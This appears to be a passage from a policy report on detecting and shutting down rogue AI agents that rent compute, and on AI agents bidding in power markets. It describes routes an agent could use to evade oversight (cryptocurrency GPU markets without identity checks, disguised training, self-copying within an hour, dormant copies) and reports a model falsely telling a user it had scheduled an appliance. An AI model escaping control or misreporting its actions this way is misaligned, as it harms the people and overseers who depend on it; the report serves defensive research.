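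A GPU's power draw can help reveal what kind of work it is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine signals from each GPU's built-in sensors once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

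Training runs were harder to detect when disguised. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 42.6 percent of runs under the hardest disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected 48 to 88 percent under a similar disguise, and at least 98 percent once they added a rule for a brief dip in power that training produces. The four disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

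These methods would help if a provider or customer already knew what a GPU was supposed to be doing. In the ROME case, they might have detected that GPUs reserved for training were mining cryptocurrency. But an agent running on a rented server is doing inference, as are many legitimate customers. Neither study tested whether power draw can distinguish the agent from those customers, and there is no obvious physical reason why it should.

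Network traffic could reveal an agent that uses a hosted model, because the agent sends a request to the model's vendor at every step of its reasoning. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that monitoring this traffic was "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But ordinary developers produce the same kind of traffic, so only unusual volume or timing would stand out. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own rented server produces no such traffic, so the company renting out the server may be the only one able to notice it.

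### Identity checks and the 2024 proposal

An identity check should at least give the provider someone to contact. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require such checks for customers who use large amounts of compute, as it does for bank customers. It acknowledged that limiting checks to these customers would miss some models used by malicious actors, but argued that monitoring everyone would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

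Providers can check legal names, phone numbers, government identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and where customers log in from. For high-risk customers, *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests using banks' stricter procedures, which can include commissioning a report on who ultimately owns a company. Some sellers ask for much less. Hyperbolic's set-up instructions, described earlier, mention only a verified email address and a deposit.

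In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American companies that rent out servers and other basic computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers (Justia, 2024). According to the National Law Review, the rule would also require these companies to report foreign customers who train large models with potential uses in cyberattacks, and would let the department restrict access for certain foreign people or places. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the identity checks would also cover foreign resellers, and that similar checks in other industries help to address risks such as fraud, theft and terrorism.

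The proposal has apparently never become a rule. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in the AI policy database AGORA described it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared since. In January 2025 the government rescinded Executive Order 14110, one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had opposed the checks as expensive, especially for small businesses, and ineffective against large-scale abuse.

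### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A separate US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls exports of advanced chips to data centres that rent out computing power to companies from certain countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Since 2009, the bureau had held that providing computing power over the internet was not itself an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that exemption.

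Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a chip exporter now needs a licence when it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A server with eight H100s provides about 1 percent of that amount.

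Neither the proposal nor the rule has much to do with agents. Both concern a customer's nationality or headquarters, and an agent has neither. An agent on an American company's account would raise no question under the November rule, even if it had stolen the login. If the 2024 proposal had become law, its effect would have depended on how the agent got its account:

- If the agent used its principal's account, the principal would already have passed any check before the agent started work.
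- If it used a stolen account, the check would identify the victim, who could at least confirm that the orders were unauthorised.
- If it tried to open an account as a foreign customer, it would need convincing documents or a person willing to act for it.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strong identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms to slow a rogue AI's spread. Requiring every buyer to be human would also exclude authorised agents, so a provider would need a way for an agent to show whom it represents.

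### Verifiable identities and "How to Count AIs"

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity distinguishes the agents themselves, so that the law can penalise the right one. Telling agents apart is difficult because they can copy themselves, merge or disappear, and because one task may involve models from several companies.

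One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own but AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Its human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. An action taken without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's.

For example, an agent renting a server would present its A-corp's certificate, and the provider would have a contract with the A-corp and a way to trace its human owner. If the server then began attacking other computers, the provider could find everything else it had rented to the same A-corp. A cloud provider needs little more than this thin identity. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that other proposals could also supply it, including a 2024 scheme by Alan Chan and others for giving IDs to AI systems.

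Their argument about thick identity is that every agent needs compute, which the A-corp would own, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control with AIs that had different goals would waste their money and fail. The surviving A-corps should then behave like single agents that respond to fines and lawsuits.

This argument has several weaknesses. Selection works only after some A-corps have failed, and they could do a lot of harm first. A fine deters only an agent that has something to lose. All 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money, and A-corps that did no better might have nothing left to pay victims. Unless the law made the human owner pay, limited liability could leave victims worse off than they are when an ordinary company deploys an agent.

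Arbel and colleagues also respond to the objections that their proposal treats AIs too much like people, that an AI might obey the law only until it was powerful enough to stop, and that A-corps could gradually take power away from humans. The last two objections are particularly serious here because an A-corp would give AIs a lawful way to accumulate compute, and human ownership limits this risk only if the owners pay attention.

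A certificate also can't stop an agent that buys only from sellers who don't ask for one. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and discuss legal mandates, but a mandate would still have to reach those sellers.

### GPU markets that take cryptocurrency

The most serious objection to all these controls is that an agent could avoid them by paying in cryptocurrency on a market that doesn't check identities. The x402 payment standard doesn't require an account, and an OpenClaw agent reportedly rented a server with bitcoin in February 2026. If enough GPUs are available this way, strict checks at the large cloud companies may only lead a rogue agent to rent elsewhere.

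Capacity is probably sufficient for small models. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one GPU, so even 1 percent of the 10,000 GPUs that io.net claims could run 100 copies. The most capable systems need more. The cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed put their minimum at 8 to 16 GPUs for standard set-ups and 72 or more for some others, which rules out sellers who offer only single machines.

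Low prices help an agent, but it still has to earn enough to cover the bill. At io.net's maximum advertised discount of 70 percent, a $2.74 GPU-hour would cost about 82 cents, or $600 a month for one GPU running continuously. The agents in the two live business tests made no profit, so they would still have needed someone else's money.

There is little public evidence on the reliability of machines rented from many independent suppliers. Any supplier could presumably unplug a machine or withdraw it from the market, which would be a particular problem for an agent that needs to run for months. The agent could keep spare copies of itself on other machines, but each would add to its rent.

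A seller that accepts cryptocurrency can still refuse a customer. io.net, for example, could close the agent's account or reject its order. A seller that doesn't require accounts could block a wallet address or switch off a machine after a complaint. Circle, which issues the USDC tokens that io.net accepts, can freeze them at a particular address. These measures work less well against an agent with several wallets, and a seller that ignores complaints may never act.

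Governments could pressure such sellers through their chip supply. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) makes certain chip exports to China conditional on the recipient using "rigorous" identity checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. A similar condition could cover GPU markets elsewhere, but it would have little effect on chips their suppliers already own.

The objection therefore holds for an agent that has money and can run on a small open-weight model. It is much weaker for an agent that depends on a closed model, because the model's vendor can cut the agent off wherever its server is. It is also weak for the runaway agents in the DN42 and ten-server examples, which were using their principals' ordinary accounts and had no reason to go elsewhere.

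### What a shutdown needs

To shut down a rogue agent, somebody has to detect it, find out who is responsible, have the authority to act and get other companies to cooperate. A 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows that a company can detect an attack without knowing who is responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation of one of its own agents. Nobody established that OpenAI's agent was the attacker until the two investigations connected.

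Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to trace an agent that uses a hosted model. If an agent keeps sending messages to a company's support desk, for example, an authorised investigator can put a unique reference code in the reply. When the agent passes the reply to its model, the code appears in the model vendor's logs. The investigator gives the vendor the code and a narrow time window, and the vendor searches for the account that received the code. If the operator might remove such codes, the investigator can instead use a distinctive combination of topic and tone that the agent needs to understand to respond.

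In tests by Bollinger and colleagues, simple codes identified the right session almost every time when nobody was trying to evade detection, and the subtler signals survived attempts to disguise them. But the method doesn't work for agents that run their own models. It also needs logs, and the researchers note that some vendors let business customers switch logging off.

Attribution matters because the right response depends on who is responsible. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants recommended incompatible responses to a simulated attack depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else. On a smaller scale, a provider that mistakes a faulty agent for a criminal customer might close the account when calling the customer would have solved the problem.

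A provider's authority to cut off an agent usually comes from its contract with the customer, which may let it suspend an account without notice, as Stripe's does. Legislation has focused on AI developers. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier AI companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency. A developer could do this to models it hosts, but not to an open-weight model running on someone else's server.

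Providers need to cooperate once an agent has copies in several places. If five providers each have an independent 90 percent chance of finding and removing the copy on their machines, they will remove all five only 59 percent of the time. With ten providers, the figure is 35 percent. Providers also need to act at about the same time, because Air and colleagues estimated that an agent needs only 30 to 60 minutes to make a new copy. If one provider acts on Monday and another on Tuesday, the second copy has a day to replace the first.

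Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that lifting containment in a catastrophic incident before removing the threat puts responders back where they started, since an AI may have left dormant copies elsewhere. The paper recommends automatic, easily reset circuit-breakers for accidents and a planned series of escalating measures against an AI that is deliberately resisting control. For a single runaway account, the natural equivalent of a circuit-breaker would be a temporary automatic pause.

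Providers already exchange some information to prevent fraud, so sharing warnings about agents is technically feasible. They have less incentive to do so, however, because fraud costs them money, while a rogue agent that pays its bills brings in revenue, at least until it harms somebody. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues thought voluntary sharing of AI safety data was "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

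### Privacy and wrongful suspension

Providers could detect more if they inspected their customers' code and data, but that would expose hospitals' records and companies' secrets to find a few bad agents. Checking sensor readings and billing records is much less intrusive. Searching a vendor's logs for one code in a narrow time window is a reasonable compromise if the vendor checks who is asking and keeps a record of each request. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that secure hardware could eventually let customers prove certain facts about their work without revealing the rest.

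False alarms are a larger obstacle to automatic suspension. Rahman and Tajdari's detector for training runs caught 98.9 percent of them and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. No detector for rogue agents is that good yet. If a provider had one, and 100 of its million accounts were running rogue agents, it would flag 99 of them and about 30,600 innocent customers. Requiring a second, independent signal of the same quality would reduce the number of innocent customers flagged to about 940, but they would still make up roughly nine in ten flagged accounts.

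The provider should match its response to the evidence. It could block new orders on a flagged account but leave existing servers running, so that a wrongly flagged business can keep operating. If a server is attacking others, the provider could disconnect it from the internet and keep its disk, which would preserve both the evidence and the customer's work. The provider can wait to close the account permanently until it has spoken to the account holder, who may be the only person able to say whether the agent had permission.

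## How would an agent buy electricity or bid in a power market?

An agent that buys electricity directly, for a data centre or a battery, could accept a supplier's tariff and choose when to draw power. It could also bid in a wholesale market, where generators sell electricity to utilities and other large buyers. However, these markets are much harder to join than the GPU markets described so far.

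### How an auction sets the price

In many parts of the US, a non-profit grid operator runs the wholesale market. ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set* explains how one of these operators chooses between generators, and CME Group's *Understanding Basics of the Power Market* adds that buyers submit bids too. For a single hour, the auction works roughly like this:

1. The owner of each generator offers a quantity of electricity at a minimum price.
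2. Buyers bid for the quantity they want, either at any price or up to a maximum.
3. The operator sorts the offers from cheapest to most expensive.
4. It accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand.
5. Every accepted seller receives, and every buyer pays, the same clearing price, which is the cost of supplying one more unit.

A small seller has good reason to offer at its true cost, because a higher offer would rarely raise the clearing price and could lose it the sale.

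Suppose three generators offer power for one hour. Wholesale markets price electricity by the megawatt-hour (MWh), which is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, so $40 per MWh is 4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Generator | Quantity offered | Minimum price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 60 MWh | $5 |
| Gas plant | 60 MWh | $40 |
| Reserve plant | 60 MWh | $120 |

Households need 100 MWh whatever it costs. They use all the wind power and 40 MWh from the gas plant, so the price is $40. A data centre's agent would like another 40 MWh, but the data centre can postpone some of its work. The result depends on how the agent bids:

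| Agent's bid | Agent gets | Clearing price | Agent pays | Households pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 MWh | $40 | $0 | $4,000 |
| 40 MWh at any price | 40 MWh | $120 | $4,800 | $12,000 |
| 40 MWh at up to $70 | 20 MWh | $70 | $1,400 | $7,000 |
| 15 MWh at up to $70 | 15 MWh | $40 | $600 | $4,000 |

If the agent bids at most $70 per MWh, it gets only the 20 MWh that the gas plant has left. The price is $70, even though no generator asked for that price, because one more MWh for the households would have to come from the agent, which bid $70 for it.

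If the agent asks for 15 MWh instead of 20, it gets three-quarters as much electricity for less than half the money. A large buyer can therefore lower the price by asking for less, and market monitors may have to decide whether that is sensible purchasing or an abuse of market power. Few agents would face this choice, because it would take about 1,470 of the eight-GPU servers priced earlier to use 15 MWh in an hour.

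### Two markets and many prices

Most US operators hold this auction twice, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates them. The day-ahead market sets a financial commitment for each hour of the next day. The real-time market then adjusts every few minutes to what people actually produce and use. If the agent buys q₁ at the day-ahead price p₁ and ends up using q₂ when the real-time price is p₂, it pays

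cost = p₁q₁ + p₂(q₂ − q₁)

Suppose the agent buys 20 MWh a day ahead at $70 per MWh, for $1,400, but the computing job fails and the agent uses none of the electricity. If the real-time price is $50, it gets $1,000 back and loses $400. If it needs 40 MWh instead and the real-time price has jumped to $500, the extra 20 MWh cost $10,000. Underestimating demand can therefore be much more expensive than overestimating it.

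European traders can also adjust their positions in an intraday market, where they buy and sell power for same-day delivery. According to Vattenfall's *What is intraday trading?*, they have traded in quarter-hour blocks on the EPEX SPOT exchange since October 2025.

Prices also differ by location. FERC divides the price at each location into the cost of producing the next unit of electricity, the cost of energy lost in transmission and the cost of congestion on power lines. In the example, if the line to the data centre were full and only the reserve plant stood on the data centre's side, the next MWh would cost $120 there and still cost $40 elsewhere. ISO New England calculates prices at 900 points, while some other regions use one price for a whole zone.

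### What stands between an agent and the market

An agent that wanted to buy wholesale power for a site would need five things:

- Registration. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., asks a company applying for full membership for formation papers, three years of audited accounts and a written risk policy. It wants identity documents for anyone who owns 10 percent or more, and checks the backgrounds of at least two people who run operations.
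- Credit. The company needs enough capital or collateral to pay its bills if a trade goes wrong.
- Metering. The operator has to know how much the site used. The Public Utility Commission of Texas describes a rule change that lets some sites meter and settle their own consumption separately from the generators they share a grid connection with.
- A grid connection. This can require a study of its own. RTO Insider reports that a Texas law of June 2025 requires a review of certain arrangements that pair new large electricity users with generators.
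- A legally responsible participant. AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026), a bulletin from the Australian Energy Regulator, warns that a company remains responsible for bids that break the rules even if software or an outside firm made them. The outside firm can be liable as well.

Credit rules are strict because members share the losses when one of them defaults. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) approved raising PJM's minimum tangible net worth for most participants from $500,000 to $1 million on 31 December 2026, then to $2 million over five years. A company can also qualify with collateral, a guarantee from another company, or more than $5 million of tangible assets. PJM expects 17 percent of its participants to miss the new thresholds in the first year. One firm objected that the rule penalises small, cautious traders, and that PJM hadn't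 shown that more capital would have prevented recent defaults. Each business in Make Me a Million-Bench started with $1,000, a thousandth of the new $1 million minimum.

Some participants don't need a meter or a grid connection. ISO New England's market admits virtual traders, who trade only financial positions and own no power plants or other assets. This would be the simplest kind of membership for an agent, but the agent would still need a registered company with capital, and it would earn or lose money without obtaining any electricity.

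Many sites reach the market through an intermediary. In Texas, the owner of a generator or a participating load must name a Qualified Scheduling Entity (QSE), according to *Resource Entities* by ERCOT, the grid operator. ERCOT's *QSE Qualification Guide* (2022) describes a QSE as a company that has signed an agreement with ERCOT and passed its tests. The QSE communicates with ERCOT and settles payments on the owner's behalf. *Should Small-Scale Data Centers Participate in the Day-Ahead Electricity Market?* (Figini and Paolone, 2026) proposes a similar route for small data centres, through a contract with the local network operator. In its case study, this could reduce costs by 22 percent compared with a conventional tariff that varies by time of day.

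An agent could therefore forecast prices, choose quantities and submit bids by itself, but only through a company that is already a member or has a contract with one. The A-corp described in the previous section, a company that humans own and AIs run, might get through some of the paperwork, but at PJM it would still need two suitable people to run operations. An agent that manages a household battery needs none of this because the electricity supplier is the market member. The agent can respond to the supplier's prices, but it doesn't bid.

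### Software that already bids

Automated bidding is routine for batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market, which settles every five minutes. Participants submit bids at the start of the day and can change them later (rebidding). The Australian Energy Regulator reports that automated systems now make the "vast majority" of rebids for batteries and renewable generators.

RenewEconomy's *It’s been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*, an opinion piece that defends bidding software, explains why battery owners use it. A battery can switch almost instantly between charging and discharging, but it holds limited energy and wears out with use. Without the software, its owner would need a large team of traders to watch the market. Products such as Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic forecast when power will be most valuable, build the bids and revise them as conditions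 change.

A good bidding system can be worth a lot of money. Large Australian batteries earned an average of A$150,000 per megawatt in 2024, according to RenewEconomy, or A$15 million for a 100-megawatt battery. Competition has since increased. Energy-Storage.news' *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year* reports that battery capacity passed 9,000 megawatts in the second quarter of 2026, while the gap between the prices at which batteries buy and sell fell to A$51 per megawatt-hour.

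People still set the bidding strategy. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) describes bidding systems as tools that carry out the owner's commercial strategy, and says that a human trader often triggers an automatic rebid by changing a setting. Fluence opposed having to disclose which rebids were automatic, so it had a reason to stress the trader's role, but RenewEconomy gives a similar account.

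European traders use algorithms heavily too. S&P Global's *Power markets boost algorithmic trading amid changing sector dynamics* (2023) reported that 83 percent of orders on EPEX SPOT came through programming interfaces. In 2024, a market study by the Dutch regulator, ACM, found that some algorithmic traders own no power plants and serve no customers (summarised in *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*). European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to notify regulators, set effective limits and keep records for five years.

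These programs differ in how they choose a bid:

| System | How it chooses a bid | Evidence of use in wholesale markets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules or optimiser | Follows set rules, or calculates the best plan for a given forecast | Widespread |
| Learning system | Adjusts its strategy according to how earlier bids paid off | Limited but growing |
| Language-model agent | Reads prices and instructions as text, then proposes a bid or uses a tool | Very little |

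Products can combine these methods, for example by giving a learned price forecast to a fixed optimiser. The Dutch study found that most algorithms followed rules with settings chosen by traders, and that self-learning algorithms were slowly coming into use. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026), which is mainly about collusion, reports that market participants are increasingly experimenting with learning.

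A badly trained system can be worse than none, which is a reason for caution. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) tested three ways to run a commercial battery on a tariff with prices that vary by time of day. The reinforcement learning system produced higher costs than having no battery, which can happen if a battery charges when power is expensive.

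The evidence on language-model agents in power markets is mostly a remark by Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) that some energy trading firms "have started to deploy agentic AI". BCG doesn't specify whether these agents place binding bids or only help traders with research.

### The March 2026 experiments

Li, Kim and Chen (2026), in *Behavioral Generative Agents for Power Dispatch and Auction*, tested language-model agents on operating a home battery and bidding in an auction for grid access. They mainly wanted to know whether the agents could stand in for human decision-makers in simulations, but both experiments compared the agents with a rational benchmark.

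In the first experiment, the model gpt-5-mini ran a 10-kilowatt-hour battery for 20 simulated days. Each day it could buy 1 kilowatt-hour, sell 1 or do nothing, and the price was equally likely to be $5 or $10. These prices are far above real ones, but only the gap between them affects the strategy. Any energy left at the end was worth nothing. The model played one of three characters, Thinker, Realist or Feeler, and the researchers ran 40 simulations for each.

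The benchmark was dynamic programming, which finds the best policy by working backwards from the last day. On day 20, the last day, a stored kilowatt-hour will sell for $7.50 on average. On day 19, an agent with one kilowatt-hour should therefore sell it if the price is $10 and keep it if the price is $5. An agent with two should sell one even at $5, because it can sell only one on the last day. Repeating this calculation back to day 1 gives the best action for every price and battery level.

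Li and colleagues added a one-day blackout on day 10, when the household could draw on the whole battery. They gave some agents examples of how a stronger model, o1-preview, had behaved in a blackout. Agents without the examples finished with little energy in the battery, as a profit-maximiser would, but didn't use the battery fully during the blackout. With the examples, all three characters emptied the battery during the blackout, and Realist and Feeler kept more energy in reserve afterwards.

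That reserve lowers profit, because every kilowatt-hour left on day 20 could have earned at least $5. But many people would pay something to avoid losing power, and the benchmark counts only money, so an evaluator has to decide how much a reserve is worth before calling the agent incompetent.

The second experiment simulated two technology companies bidding for the right to draw power for data centres at two sites. The auction ran in rounds, and a company that wanted to displace the highest bidder had to raise the price by a minimum amount. The companies valued the sites as follows:

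| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | $4 million | $6 million |
| Company 2 | $8 million | $4 million |

The benchmark was straightforward bidding. In each round, a company works out which sites would be profitable at the current minimum prices, then bids exactly those minimums. If both companies do this, each site should sell for around $4 million, the price at which the company that values it less drops out. Company 2 wins site A and gains about $4 million, while company 1 wins site B and gains about $2 million.

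Li and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b three different sets of instructions and ran 30 simulations with each:

| Instructions | Result |
|---|---|
| The auction's rules only | Bid highest, and sometimes kept bidding after its rival had withdrawn |
| Maximise profit in the next round | Closely matched straightforward bidding |
| Maximise profit at the end of the auction | Bid above the benchmark, but below the agent that had only the rules |

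The agent that bid against itself had treated "securing" a site as the goal. If this led company 1 to raise its own price for site B by $1 million, the company would lose half its gain.

The close match in the middle row is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because the instructions almost spelled out the benchmark strategy. They told the agent to compare every combination of sites and explained how much to bid in each situation. The experiment also had only two bidders and omitted the rules that real auctions of this type use to keep bidders active. The match is better evidence that an agent's bidding depends heavily on its instructions than that an agent can find a good strategy by itself.

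### Other tests of language-model agents

Agents have also traded with each other. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated a local market in which ten households with solar panels sold power to ten others over 100 daily rounds. Households could instead sell to the utility at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour or buy from it at 20 cents.

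Agents running on gpt-5-mini traded successfully from the start. A simpler learning program, which tried different prices and gradually favoured those that paid best, needed about 40 rounds to trade as much. But when every household used the language model, the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a theoretical equilibrium of 15. The buyers' saving therefore fell from 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to 2, even though they traded as much as before.

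The most detailed test concerns household appliances. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, asked five language models to schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger on a British tariff with a new price every half hour. An exact optimiser supplied the cheapest possible schedule for comparison. Three of the models also managed a full week of archived prices:

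| Method | Electricity cost for the week |
|---|---|
| Start everything immediately | £72.13 |
| Timer set to midnight | £51.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | £25.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | £24.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | £24.63 |
| Optimiser using prices only | £24.62 |
| Optimiser that also knew the solar output | £24.10 |

The models did well, but an ordinary optimiser that ignored the solar panels was a penny cheaper than the best of them, so there was no reason to use a language model on cost alone. Its advantage is that a resident can write "the car must be ready before work" instead of entering the deadline as a technical setting.

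The models differed more when a request conflicted with a firm limit. GPT-4o-mini exceeded a household cap of 9 kilowatts in every run, while Claude always stayed within it. Claude and Gemini both explained one deadline correctly and then chose a start time half an hour too late. When Claude had to write its commands as ordinary text, it sometimes told the user that it had scheduled an appliance when it had not. In a power market, if an agent reported a purchase it hadn't made, its site would have to pay the real-time price.

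Jonah and colleagues conclude that a separate program with fixed rules should check every schedule before any device acts on it. *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026) tested a similar safeguard. The checker blocked every invalid schedule, and its feedback helped two Qwen models produce valid schedules in all six cases. One model's schedules still cost 18.56 percent more than the optimum, so a checker can keep schedules valid without making the agent good at saving money.

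These tests used small or older models, so they are more useful for identifying errors to look for than for estimating how often the strongest current agents make them.

### How to measure a bidding agent

An evaluator can start by comparing the agent's cost or profit with the best possible result. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) does this for a learning system by building a simple market whose best strategy is known. The system's only rival always bids at cost, so any shortfall in profit comes from the system's own bidding. Checking only whether its strategy has stopped changing would be misleading, because it may have settled on a bad one.

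Jonah and colleagues measure how much of the available saving an agent captures:

share captured = (C_simple − C_agent) / (C_simple − C_best)

With the midnight timer as the simple method, GPT-4o-mini's share is (51.27 − 24.63) / (51.27 − 24.10), or 98 percent. A poor simple method makes every agent look better, so the evaluator should choose a sensible one. If the optimiser knows future prices and the agent doesn't, the evaluator should also compare the agent with an optimiser that has the same forecasts as the agent.

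Revenue from real markets is harder to interpret because battery owners have different contracts and appetites for risk. Modo Energy's *NEM battery bidding* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the top battery in each Australian region captured 1.4 to 3 times the share of available revenue that the bottom one did, but a low-earning battery may be doing what its owner wants.

The cost should include the real-time settlement and any penalties for failing to consume or deliver as promised. Otherwise an agent could lower its measured cost by buying too little a day ahead. Evaluators should also count bids that the site could not physically carry out, even if nothing went wrong. Australian rules require a participant's equipment to be able to comply with its bids at all times.

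Short tests are likely to miss rare price spikes. Suppose a site uses 20 megawatts all year and pays $50 per MWh, except for ten hours over two days, when the price is $5,000 per MWh. Those ten hours cost $1 million, compared with about $8.8 million for the rest of the year. A test in a randomly chosen week would miss both days about 96 percent of the time. Evaluators should therefore add price spikes and outages to their tests, and report the worst result as well as the average. In Jonah and colleagues' first experiment, Qwen-3's typical schedule matched the optimum, but its worst one cost more than twice as much.

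Past price spikes are convenient for testing an agent, but a language model may have memorized them in training. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a study of stock trading, tested for this by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022 without giving it any data. A model could similarly have memorized the February 2021 spike in Texas power prices. Using prices from after the model's training, or invented ones, avoids the problem. The same agent can also trade differently on the same days, according to the study, so an evaluation needs more than one run.

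Finally, the evaluation should test whether an agent stays within its position limits, which cap how much it may commit to buy or sell. An agent limited to 20 MWh for an hour could break that limit by buying 20 MWh in the day-ahead market and another 20 MWh in the intraday market, even though neither order breaks it alone. Breaches need a separate score because they can improve the financial score. When GPT-4o-mini's schedules broke the household's limits, they looked cheaper than the best permissible ones.

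The AER considers automated bidding riskier when bids go straight to the market operator without the participant being able to verify or adjust them. People can't review every bid in a five-minute market, so much of the checking has to be done by an automatic checker. An evaluator should record every bid the agent tried to submit, including those the checker blocked, because if the checker has to stop a bid every hour, a single fault in it could leave the company with a position it can't afford.

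## What can go wrong when an agent reschedules its own workloads?

An agent that never bids in a power market can still lower a site's electricity bill by changing when and where computing jobs run. How much freedom it has depends on the job. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts training a model with answering users' requests. Training keeps thousands of GPUs near full power for days or months, but it can stop at a checkpoint (a saved copy of its progress) and resume later. A chatbot user's request can't be held until power is cheaper, but it can be sent to a data centre in another state.

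Batch work, such as labelling an archive of photographs by Friday, is the easiest to move. A long training run is easy to delay but awkward to relocate, because its checkpoint and training data have to move too.

### Filling the cheapest hours first

Suppose a job needs E megawatt-hours of electricity within T hours, and the site can draw at most P megawatts. If the price in hour t is pₜ and the job uses eₜ megawatt-hours in that hour, the scheduler has to minimise

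cost = Σ pₜeₜ, for t = 1 to T

The amounts eₜ must add up to E, and none can be negative or exceed P × 1 hour. If the job can pause without penalty, the best plan is to fill the cheapest hour up to the limit, then the next cheapest, until the work is done.

For example, a job needs 10 MWh, the site's limit is 5 MW, and the next four hours cost $90, $40, $30 and $70 per MWh:

| Plan | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Cost |
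|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 2.5 MWh | 2.5 MWh | 2.5 MWh | 2.5 MWh | $575 |
| Cheapest hours first | 0 | 5 MWh | 5 MWh | 0 | $350 |
| Same, with a 4 MW limit | 0 | 4 MWh | 4 MWh | 2 MWh | $420 |
| Deadline after two hours | 5 MWh | 5 MWh | – | – | $650 |

Using the cheapest hours saves $225, or 39 percent. The tight deadline leaves no choice of hours and nearly doubles the cost, so overstating a workload's urgency can be expensive.

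The $350 plan also depends on spare hardware, because it leaves half of the site's capacity unused. If that half were eight-GPU servers like those priced earlier, the site could rent out about 7,840 GPU-hours for roughly $21,500, almost 100 times the saving on electricity. Shifting jobs to save money therefore makes sense mainly for GPUs that would be idle for part of the day anyway.

Savings are smaller at real prices. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) simulated a fleet of data centres on California's 2025 prices and reduced its energy cost by 6.3 percent for the same work. Most of that, 3.8 percentage points, came from running GPUs at more efficient power limits regardless of the price. Moving jobs to different times saved 2.3 points, and moving them between sites saved only 0.2, because prices at the sites rose and fell together.

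### Trials in working data centres

By 2021, Google had a system that rescheduled computing jobs to reduce emissions. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (2021), by the company's engineers, describes how the system sets hourly computing limits for each cluster (a group of connected servers) a day ahead, using forecasts of computing demand and of the emissions from each unit of electricity. When a limit is tight, flexible jobs wait until later in the day.

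The first trial of this kind on AI hardware took place in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tested software from Emerald AI on 256 GPUs in a commercial data centre. Each job had a label that limited how much it could slow down over three to six hours. Flex 0 allowed no slowdown, and Flex 1, 2 and 3 allowed 10, 25 and 50 percent.

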